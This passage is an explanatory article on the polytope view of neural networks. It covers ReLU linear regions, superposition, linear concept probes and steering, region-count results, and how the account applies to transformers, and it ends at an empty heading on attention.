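# The polytope view of neural networks: linear regions, activation clusters and linear concept probes

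## Activations, directions and linear probes

The polytope view is an account of how neural networks represent what they have learned. It starts from the fact that a network whose units switch on and off divides the space of its internal states into a vast number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within each region, the network acts as a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. On the polytope view, the natural units of meaning are groups of neighbouring regions, which single neurons or directions only approximate. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gave the view its name. The view matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, because one of the field's standard tools, the linear probe, uses one fixed direction to detect a concept.

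### Layers and activation space

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each of its units (or neurons) computes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. The function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is "on" when its sum is above zero, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. For example, a sum of 3 gives an output of 3, and a sum of −3 gives 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, the network could compute only an affine map, however many layers it had, because composing affine maps always gives another affine map.

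When a network processes an input, such as a photograph, each unit in a layer takes a numerical value. A layer of 512 units therefore turns the photograph into 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. That space is the layer's activation space, and the point is the photograph's activation at that layer.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every later layer adds its output to that vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary units, both read from the stream through a linear map and write back to it by addition. This arithmetic favours no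 coordinate over another, because rotating the whole stream and counter-rotating every matrix that touches it would give the same model. In practice, though, some coordinates stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that trained the models, which rescales each coordinate separately.

### The linear representation hypothesis

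If single coordinates have no special claim to meaning, directions might. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the phrase popular. In their formulation each feature of the input, such as the presence of a curve, has its own direction Wᵢ, and the activation is a sum:

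x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. The features may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear.

The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis predates the term. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a fixed displacement. Elhage and colleagues also argue that linear representations suit the way networks compute. A unit begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would need several layers to extract. What a network learns about a direction may also carry over to inputs far from its training examples. Directions are convenient for researchers too, who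 can measure a concept with one dot product and change it with one addition. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The survey also criticizes how loosely people use the term. The strong reading, that all features are directions, has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Almost no result could refute the weak reading, that some features are directions, because a feature that fails the test doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the hypothesis for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature alone can determine whether the hypothesis holds. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only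 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

There is some reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful in a layer of ReLU units, unlike in the residual stream, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier long used as a test case in interpretability research, that responds to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats. A high value on this neuron does not indicate whether the picture contains a dog or a lamp post.

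One explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because an active feature also registers slightly on every direction that overlaps with its own.

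Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features, two dimensions, and each feature absent 90% of the time, the trained model arranged the five feature directions as a pentagon. In a simplified version where every direction has length 1, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readouts before the bias and ReLU are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. A bias of −0.31 on every readout lowers the neighbours to zero and feature 1 to 0.69, and the ReLU then sets the negative readouts to zero, which removes the interference. A purely linear model can't remove interference this way, and Elhage and colleagues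 found that such a model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3, which are 144° apart, are both active, each reduces the other to 0.19, which is below the threshold. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so it comes out at 0.31 after the threshold is subtracted from the total of 0.62. The output therefore omits both features that were present and includes one that was absent. Superposition works only if features are sparse enough that such collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks. Where it does, the meaning of an overlapping direction depends on later thresholds, which a list of directions omits.

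### How researchers fit a linear probe

Suppose a concept does have a direction. Finding it takes a set of inputs with the concept, a set without it, and the activations of both. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool, a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer of a finished or half-trained network. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

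sign(w · x + b)

where x is now the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a single number. The points where w · x + b = 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to w, and the probe's output is "present" on the side that w points towards. Changing b slides the boundary along without turning it.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x+b)), and adjusts w and b together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It usually includes a penalty on the squared length of w to discourage overfitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one of its two kinds of probe this way, after rescaling the activations to zero mean and unit variance.

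The other common recipe involves no optimisation at all. Average the activations with the concept to get μ⁺, average those without it to get μ⁻, and set

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary halfway between the projected means, so b = −w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2.

These methods can give different directions on the same data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Take a two-dimensional activation space in which the truth of a sentence shifts the activation by (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false. An unrelated property, such as sentence length, independently shifts it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1). True sentences then sit at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction along which truth varies, but it makes a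 poor classifier because two of the four points project onto the decision boundary. Logistic regression converges to the direction (1, −1), which is unaffected by length and separates the classes perfectly but is 45° away from the truth direction. For classification, the paper corrects the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This tilts the boundary and leaves the original difference available as the candidate concept direction.

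### Reading a concept and using it

Researchers use probes to test whether a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer's activations. They also test separately whether the network uses the probe's direction, meaning that moving the activation along it changes the output in the corresponding way.

High probe accuracy shows only that a concept can be read from the activations, and even this evidence can mislead, because the probe may have memorised which words carry which label. Experimenters usually check for this with a control task, in which they train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its score from the first probe's. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this control at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. Probe scores usually rose throughout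 training, but the training loss's sensitivity to the same concept's directions changed differently. For several concepts it peaked and then fell, so a concept can remain readable while the loss depends on it less.

In the two-dimensional example, the logistic direction can be used to read truth from an activation, but adding it to make a false sentence "true" also changes the sentence's apparent length, because (1, −1) is twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe's w measures activations, while a displacement v changes them, so the two transform differently when the space is re-described through an invertible matrix A. The displacement becomes Av, whereas w is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

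Marks and Tegmark compared logistic-regression and difference-of-means directions in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fitted truth probes on statements about cities, added the resulting directions to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. A difference of means fitted to probable versus improbable text classified truth poorly overall but still scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because the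 true statements in the Spanish set are also the probable ones. If so, an intervention can succeed even when the direction represents something other than what it is labeled as.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a starker failure with regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. They fitted the birth years of famous people from the activations of Llama-2-7B, then tested each probe's direction by copying one person's value along it into another person's activation. Ordinary least squares, with no penalty on w, fitted the data best. Yet interventions along its direction left the model's error at 13.7, the same as no intervention, while a probe with a well-chosen penalty brought it down to 7.1. The cause is visible in the formula for the weight that the fit gives to each principal direction of the data:

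weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ at zero, a direction along which the activations barely vary gets an enormous weight from a trace of chance covariance. Fresh data would have exposed this particular probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on examples it had not seen. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, fresh data would have exposed nothing: the useless probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the one that could steer the model. Their theory does not cover logistic probes, so it is a warning for those and not yet a result about them.

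### One direction for every input

The method assumes that the same vector works for every input, whether the aim is to read a concept or to change it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) calls this the fixed-direction assumption, meaning that the projection onto one direction increases with the presence of the concept. The formula sign(w · x + b) uses the same w for every x.

In a ReLU network, the activation's position determines which later units are on, and each combination of on and off units gives a different affine map. The same step along w can therefore change the network's output differently at different points, unlike the output of a linear probe. Probes nevertheless work, often very well. Black and colleagues proposed still using directions, but treating them as valid only within groups of neighbouring regions whose maps are similar. How much this restriction matters depends on how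 much the maps differ across the activations that real inputs produce.

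## How a ReLU network divides its space into linear regions

The maps differ between regions because units switch on and off. A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b switches where w · x + b equals zero. These points form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The unit outputs w · x + b on one side of the hyperplane and 0 on the other. A linear probe's decision boundary is also a hyperplane, but it has no effect on the network.

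A layer of N units has N hyperplanes, which cut the space into cells. Within a cell no unit switches on or off, so a single list of N ones and zeros, recording which units are on, describes the whole cell. This list is the activation pattern, which Black and colleagues call a spline code. Each cell is the overlap of N half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, so the cell is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Some cells extend to infinity.

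Here x can be a picture or the activation at any layer. If x is an activation, the regions divide that layer's activation space, and the boundaries come from units in later layers. Black and colleagues drew such boundaries in the 40,768-dimensional activation space of a late layer of InceptionV1, and note that an earlier layer would have many more boundaries. Which region an activation belongs to therefore depends on which later units one includes.

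### The affine map inside a region

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2. Take one activation pattern and put its ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D. Multiplying by D leaves the "on" units alone and sets the "off" units to zero, which is what the ReLU does to them anyway. So everywhere in that region

f(x) = W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2

Multiplying this out gives (W2·D·W1)·x + (W2·D·b1 + b2), which is a matrix times x plus a constant. The matrix W2·D·W1 is the local Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one output per unit of change in one input, and is constant throughout the region because D is. With two hidden layers the Jacobian is W3·D2·W2·D1·W1, and deeper networks follow the same pattern.

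In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) work through a small network by hand. They run an input through it, note which units are off, set those rows of the weight matrices and biases to zero, and multiply out to get the affine map for that input's region. Each unit also gives one inequality (its sum is above zero, or below), and the region is where all of these inequalities hold. The map at a given point x can be found without listing the regions, since automatic differentiation gives the Jacobian J there and the constant is f(x) − J·x.

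### A network with four regions

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The first unit switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the second along x1 = x2. The two lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and make four regions.

| h1 | h2 | Where | Output y | Change in y per unit of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 < x2 | 0 | 0 |
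| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 < x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | +1 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 > x2 | −2x1 + 2x2 | −2 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | −x1 + 3x2 − 1 | −1 |

Changing x1 affects the output y differently in each of the four regions. Raising x1 increases y in one region, decreases it at different rates in two others, and has no effect in the fourth. A researcher who measured the effect in one region and reported it as the meaning of the x1 direction would be wrong about the other three.

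Changing an input's length without changing its direction can change the sign of the output. The point (0.4, 0.2) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.2, so y = −0.4. Doubling it to (0.8, 0.4) gives h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.4, so y = −0.6. Multiplying the original point by 10 gives (4, 2), where h1 = 5 and h2 = 2, so y = +1. A linear map that gave −0.4 for the first point would give −0.8 and −4 for the other two.

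The −1 bias in the first unit causes this, and trained networks generally have biases too. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, point out that if all biases are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the "off" units off and scales the rest by that number. They used this to compare photographs of faces in a way that ignored overall brightness. Without the −1, the three outputs here would be 0.2, 0.4 and 2, and their sign would depend only on the input's direction.

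### Crossing one boundary

Two regions that share a face have activation patterns that differ in exactly one unit. The face lies on that unit's boundary, and a second unit could switch there only if its boundary coincided with the first one's, which requires a special choice of weights, such as two identical units. So D changes in one diagonal entry, and the Jacobian changes by

± a·wᵀ

where w is the unit's incoming weights (its row of W1) and a is its outgoing weights (its column of W2). A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same vector w. In the example, switching on h1 always adds (1, 1) to the Jacobian, taking (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (−2, 2) to (−1, 3). Switching on h2 always adds −2 times (1, −1), or (−2, 2).

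The network's output is continuous at the boundary because the unit's output is zero there. The slope changes only for movements with a component along w, so a step parallel to the boundary has the same effect in both regions. A unit therefore matters for a concept direction v to the extent that its w overlaps with v. A path could cross many boundaries whose w is at right angles to v without changing the effect of a step along v.

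The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the length of a times the length of w. Black and colleagues argue that neighbouring regions therefore have similar maps unless some weights are unusually large. The change should be compared with the whole Jacobian, which is a sum of terms a·wᵀ, one for each unit that is on. In the example, the change from (−2, 2) to (−1, 3) is half the size of the original Jacobian, which is unsurprising with only two units.

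For a wider layer, the change in the Jacobian between regions can be estimated roughly. Suppose 500 units are on, all with weights of similar size, and the outgoing weights have random signs. The terms then add up like the steps of a random walk, so the Jacobian is about √500 times the size of one term. Flipping one unit changes it by 1/√500, or about 4%, and flipping 100 units changes it by √(100/500), or about 45%. By this estimate, neighbouring regions have nearly the same Jacobian, but the similarity fades within a hundred or so crossings. Trained weights are not random, however. The estimate also fails where the large terms in the Jacobian cancel, because what is left may be no bigger than one unit's contribution.

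The same formula holds in a deeper network, where w is the gradient of the unit's sum with respect to x and a is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit.

### Later layers and bent boundaries

We can add a second-layer unit, g = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5). The value inside its ReLU is y + 0.5, so g switches on or off where y = −0.5. In the two regions where h2 is off, y is never negative, so g is always on. Where only h2 is on, −2x1 + 2x2 = −0.5 gives the line x2 = x1 − 0.25. Where both are on, −x1 + 3x2 − 1 = −0.5 gives a flatter line, x2 = x1/3 + 1/6. The two pieces meet at (0.625, 0.375), on the boundary of h1.

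The boundary of g is thus a single line with a kink where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that later units' boundaries always have this structure, apart from degenerate weights. Inside any region of the earlier layers, a later unit's boundary follows a single hyperplane, because the unit's sum is an affine function of x there. When the boundary crosses into the next region, the affine function changes and the hyperplane tilts. They call the result a bent hyperplane.

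Unlike a flat boundary, a bent one can form a closed ring, cross itself or come in separate pieces. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a network in which three first-layer lines make seven regions. One second-layer unit then adds a closed ring of six segments around the middle region, cutting each of the other six in two.

Each region is still convex, because a new boundary is flat inside each existing region, and a flat cut divides a convex region into two convex regions. In the example, the third unit splits two of the four regions, which makes six. The set of points where g is on is not convex, because of the kink in its boundary, but it consists of four convex regions.

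Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which much of the literature conflates. An activation region is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network's output is a single affine function. Suppose the network's only output is g. Where g is inactive, the output is 0 whether or not h1 is active, so the two activation regions on either side of h1's boundary there merge into one linear region. A linear region formed this way need not be convex. For typical weights, though, most activation regions have their own affine map, and the number of activation regions is close to the number of linear regions.

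### From mixtures of linear models to splines

The idea predates its use in interpretability. Nair and Hinton's paper on restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that model the distribution of their data, ends by describing one with N rectified units as a mixture of up to 2^N linear models. They wanted a more efficient alternative to ordinary mixture models. If an ordinary mixture model needs K components for images of one digit, it needs K² for images of two independent digits, whereas rectified units provide the extra components with a modest number of additional units. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) applied the same idea to deep classifiers in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They observe that the only nonlinearity in such a network is the selection of which units are active, and that once this is fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. The linear models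 share parameters, so neighbouring ones resemble each other. After a standard random initialisation, about half of the hidden units output exactly zero, so D is roughly half ones and half zeros.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, put the observation into the language of approximation theory. A spline is a function made of simple pieces, and a max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions:

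max(a₁ · x + c₁, a₂ · x + c₂, …)

A max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions, called its pieces. A ReLU unit has two pieces, w · x + b and 0. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, also fits this formula. A layer is a list of these splines, called a max-affine spline operator, and a network is a composition of layers. The slopes and offsets of the pieces determine the regions, since a boundary is where two pieces tie for largest. Smooth units such as GELU, along with gating and attention, do not fit the formula exactly.

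The spline formulation also gives the rows of the local Jacobian an interpretation. For a classifier, each class's score is the inner product of the input with one row, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this row a template for the class, but one that depends on the input, because the Jacobian differs between regions. Some later methods add the rows into a single vector, the Jacobian centroid. Balestriero and Baraniuk's longer paper, *Mad Max* (2018), treats two inputs as similar when they share a region and measures the distance between images by comparing their region codes. Black and colleagues took a similar approach four years later and borrowed the word "spline" for their codes.

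### How many regions there are

N units have 2^N possible activation patterns, so there are at most 2^N regions. Most patterns usually don't occur. The three-unit network above has eight possible patterns but only six regions, because g is always on when h2 is off.

For a single layer the exact maximum is a classical result about hyperplanes. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use it as their starting point. With N units and d input dimensions, the largest possible number of regions is

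C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. Hyperplanes in general position always reach this number. If d is at least N, the sum equals 2^N. If d is much smaller than N, it is roughly N^d / d!, which grows polynomially with N.

Depth can raise the maximum enormously, because early layers can fold the space. Consider one input x and three units combined as ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2). As x goes from 0 to 3 the sum climbs to 1, falls back to 0 and climbs to 1 again, so three intervals land on top of one another. If a unit in the next layer switches when this sum passes 0.5, it switches at x = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. One unit has produced three boundaries, and a further fold would multiply them again. Montúfar and colleagues use this construction to prove that some network with L layers of n units each has at least

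⌊n/d⌋^(d·(L−1)) · (C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d))

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The number grows exponentially with depth.

Their theorem concerns the best choice of weights, while Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions ordinary weights give. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the trivial upper limit on the number of regions is 2^96, about 8 × 10^28. The folding construction guarantees that some setting of the weights gives at least 34.7 million. A single layer of 96 units would have at most 4,657. Hanin and Rolnick found that randomly initialised three-layer networks of this shape have about 4,600, close to their prediction of 96²/2 = 4,608, so on average the extra layers add almost no regions.

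They also proved that, for random weights and biases, the expected number of regions per unit volume is at most (T·N)^d / d!, where T depends on how steep the units' gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. The reason is easiest to see along a line, where a unit adds many boundaries only if its sum repeatedly rises and falls past its threshold. The folding construction achieves this by placing every threshold in the middle of a tuned zigzag, but a random threshold will usually miss the zigzag unless the swings are large. The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays bounded during training, but in their experiments training never changed the number of regions by more than a small factor, even when the labels were random and the network had to memorise them.

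Along a straight line through the input space, the observed number of affine pieces is also far below the proven maximum. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a line crosses at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… pieces, where nᵢ is the number of units in layer i. For three layers of 32 units, this bound is 35,937. Hanin and Rolnick counted roughly 96 pieces, or about one per unit, in a network of this shape trained on handwritten digits.

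Training on harder tasks doesn't reliably increase the number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number rose slightly as networks had more to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. Qi and colleagues, using small networks and random labels, found that the number dropped sharply as they added examples, and that in the hardest cases the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the lowest counts in both come from networks that learned poorly.

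Gaines and Bi provide, in effect, an independent check. They trained small networks with four inputs to classify points from three round clusters, then enumerated every region. The last column of this table gives the single-layer formula's result for the same number of units.

| Hidden units | Arrangement | Regions found by Gaines and Bi (average) | Maximum for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 layers of 8 | 2,245 | 2,517 |
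| 16 | 4 layers of 4 | 448 | 2,517 |
| 32 | 2 layers of 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 32 | 4 layers of 8 | 35,767 | 41,449 |
| 48 | 3 layers of 16 | 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 64 | 4 layers of 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 |

The region counts are within about 15% of the single-layer network's count, except in the network whose layers are only four units wide, which has far fewer regions. In trained networks of this size, the number of regions depends almost entirely on the number of units and very little on depth.

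The number of regions is "surprisingly few" only when the input has few dimensions, because the exponent in N^d is the dimension of the space. Interpretability researchers study spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A single layer of 512 units with a 512-dimensional input has up to 2^512 regions, about 10^154. Almost all of them would contain no points from any dataset, which is the practical reason the polytope view works with groups of regions.

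A large number of regions is also weak evidence that the function is complicated. Sattelberg and colleagues found that they could cluster the regions of small networks and keep much of the accuracy, which suggests that many of the regions' affine maps are nearly redundant.

### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi describe how the regions are arranged, which a count leaves out. They treat each region as a node in a graph and join two nodes if their regions share a face. They prove that in d dimensions the average region has at most 2d neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. In the four-dimensional experiments, the average was 7.85 for the largest networks, just under the limit of 8. Each region is defined by one inequality per unit, but most of these inequalities are slack, so only a few units can switch at the edge of a typical region in a low-dimensional space.

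Distances in this graph are short. For a network with ℓ layers of width at most m, the number of faces one must cross between the two most distant regions is at most of order (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the input dimension d. In practice the number was far smaller. For four layers of 16 units, Gaines and Bi estimate 76 crossings with four inputs and 71 with five, although the fifth input multiplied the number of regions by eight.

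The network has 64 units, so two activation patterns can differ in at most 64 places. If the shortest route between two regions really takes 76 crossings, it must cross some unit's boundary more than once. Gaines and Bi warn that comparing the activation patterns at the two ends would miss this, and the three-unit example shows why. On the straight line from (0.4, 0.2) to (4, 2), g switches off, h1 switches on, and g switches back on. The path crosses boundaries three times, but the patterns at its ends differ only in h1. Any measure of boundary density that compares patterns only at the endpoints therefore gives a lower bound on the number of crossings.

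Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which is the limit on the average over all regions. This was true of networks trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and California house prices. For the two image sets, they used a low-dimensional hidden layer as the starting space. They don't have an explanation for the pattern, but it suggests that statistics for all regions, most of which are empty, may not apply to the regions that matter for a network's behaviour.

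### Exact maps without meanings

Within a region, the affine map reproduces the network's output exactly, whereas most methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it only approximate that output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use this map to break a prediction into one contribution per input feature. They report that their procedure replicated individual predictions without error on both tabular and image data.

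The four-region network shows both the appeal and the limits of such an account. At (0.8, 0.4) the map is −x1 + 3x2 − 1, so x1 contributes −0.8, x2 contributes +1.2 and the constant contributes −1, which add up to the output of −0.6. Halving the input to (0.4, 0.2) moves it into a region where the slope in x1 is twice as steep, so x1 still contributes −0.8. Each breakdown is correct only within its own region, and the nearest boundary to (0.8, 0.4) is just 0.14 away. In a network with thousands of units instead of two, some boundary is likely to lie much closer.

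The boundaries between regions need not coincide with the boundaries between classes. Suppose the sign of y decides between two classes. If we scale up the point (0.4, 0.2), h1 switches on at a factor of 1.67, which changes the formula for y but leaves y negative. The sign changes at a factor of 5, inside a region, where no unit switches, so the same formula gives different classes on either side of that point.

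The more basic limitation is that the derivation applies to any weights. An untrained network also divides its space into convex regions, with one exact affine map in each, and Hanin and Rolnick's theorem starts from such random networks. After training, the number of regions is about the same. The existence of regions is therefore no evidence that they correspond to concepts. For regions to correspond to concepts, the trained weights would have to place inputs with similar meanings in regions with similar maps, and put more boundaries between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with the same meaning. Black and colleagues present these as predictions to test. They also concede that regions are far harder to reason about than directions, and would have to predict more to justify the added difficulty.

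## How far the account holds for transformers

The exact result requires every part of a network to be affine or piecewise affine, and four parts of a typical language model are neither. The units usually apply smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and many models multiply pairs of units. Normalisation layers divide each activation vector by its size. Attention multiplies activations by one another and passes the products through an exponential.

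### Smooth units and soft activation patterns

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses a unit called GELU, and some later models use one called Swish. Both multiply the unit's sum z by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), β sets how steeply the multiplier rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ReLU's multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so ones and zeros are enough to describe its state.

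Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, derive Swish, z · sigmoid(βz), from the ReLU's two pieces, z and 0. The ReLU outputs the larger piece. Their soft version averages the two, weighting each by a probability proportional to e raised to its value. The piece z gets probability e^z / (e^z + 1), which is sigmoid(z), so the average is z · sigmoid(z), or Swish with β = 1. The activation pattern becomes a list of these probabilities, called a soft activation pattern. Swish approaches the ReLU as β grows, and at β = 0 it is the linear function z/2.

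With β = 1, a unit whose sum z is 3 is 95% on and outputs 2.86. At z = −3, it is 5% on and outputs −0.14. The sharp boundary has become a band, and a unit far outside it behaves much like a ReLU. Inside the band, the output is a weighted mixture of two affine maps, and its slope depends on both their slopes and how the weights change with z. At z = 3, mixing the slopes alone would give 0.95, but the true slope is 1.09 because raising z also raises the weight on the "on" piece. A layer with thousands of units will nearly always have some in the band, so no neighbourhood is exactly affine.

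In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) recover regions by replacing each smooth unit with a small ReLU network that matches it closely on a given dataset. The regions therefore belong to the replacement rather than the original model. Many replacements would satisfy the same error limit, and a stricter limit generally needs more linear pieces, so the number and position of the boundaries depend partly on the researcher's choices. The error guarantee covers the model's outputs but not its slopes, which determine the effect of a step along a concept direction.

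### Gated units

A gated unit multiplies two functions of its input. The version in Meta's Llama 3 models, SwiGLU, computes

Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx

where W and Z are two weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, notes that such units are now the norm in language models, and expands the simpler case in which a ReLU replaces Swish. For a single input x, a unit whose gate is on computes

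(Gx + g)(Ux + u) = GU·x² + (gU + Gu)·x + gu

so the network is piecewise quadratic. The simplest example is ReLU(x) · x, which is 0 for negative x and x² for positive x. Its slope is 6 at x = 3 and 8 at x = 4, although nothing has switched in between.

The on/off pattern remains, and the boundaries in the first layer are still flat because each gate switches along a hyperplane. The change in the Jacobian at a boundary still has rank one, but its size is proportional to the other factor in the product, so it varies along the boundary and is zero wherever that factor is zero. In the next layer, the sum inside each gate is a quadratic function of x, so its boundary can curve and the regions need not be convex.

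Queiruga also tested whether the extra curvature helps. On a smooth one-dimensional curve, with up to 50 units, the error fell as the number of units to the power −3.08 for gated units and −2.13 for ordinary ones. The advantage was smaller on real data. The exponents were −0.39 and −0.25 on a set of airfoil measurements, and both were −0.09 on California house prices. These were shallow networks on small problems, so it is still unknown how much curvature a language model's gated layers use over a typical step.

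### Normalisation

The common RMSNorm layer computes x / r(x), where r(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate of x. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate first, which is a linear step. Both usually then rescale each coordinate by a learned constant.

For x = (3, 4), r is 3.54 and the output is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling x to (6, 8) doubles r as well, and the output stays the same. The Jacobian shows this too:

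(1/r) · (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The second term cancels any movement along x itself. If a step has cosine c with x, the response is √(1 − c²) times what it would be with a constant divisor. That is a loss of 0.5% for c = 0.1 and of 20% for c = 0.6. Treating r as constant is therefore a good approximation for small steps along most directions in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly perpendicular to the activation. It is a poor one for a concept direction that makes up much of the activation.

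Normalisation also changes the shape of the boundaries. A unit that reads the normalised activation switches where w · x / r(x) + b = 0, which is where the angle between x and w reaches a certain value. In the residual stream, this boundary is a cone around w, and it is flat only if b is zero. Whether the unit is on therefore depends on the activation's direction, not its length.

This weakens one argument for the polytope view. In a plain ReLU network, scaling up an activation can switch units on or off and so change its meaning. In a transformer, multiplying a residual-stream activation x by 10 leaves the input to the next block unchanged. The scaling still has an effect later, because the block's output is added to 10x instead of x, so the sum points in a different direction. Strengthening only one feature also changes the activation's direction, so it can switch units in the next block.

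### Attention

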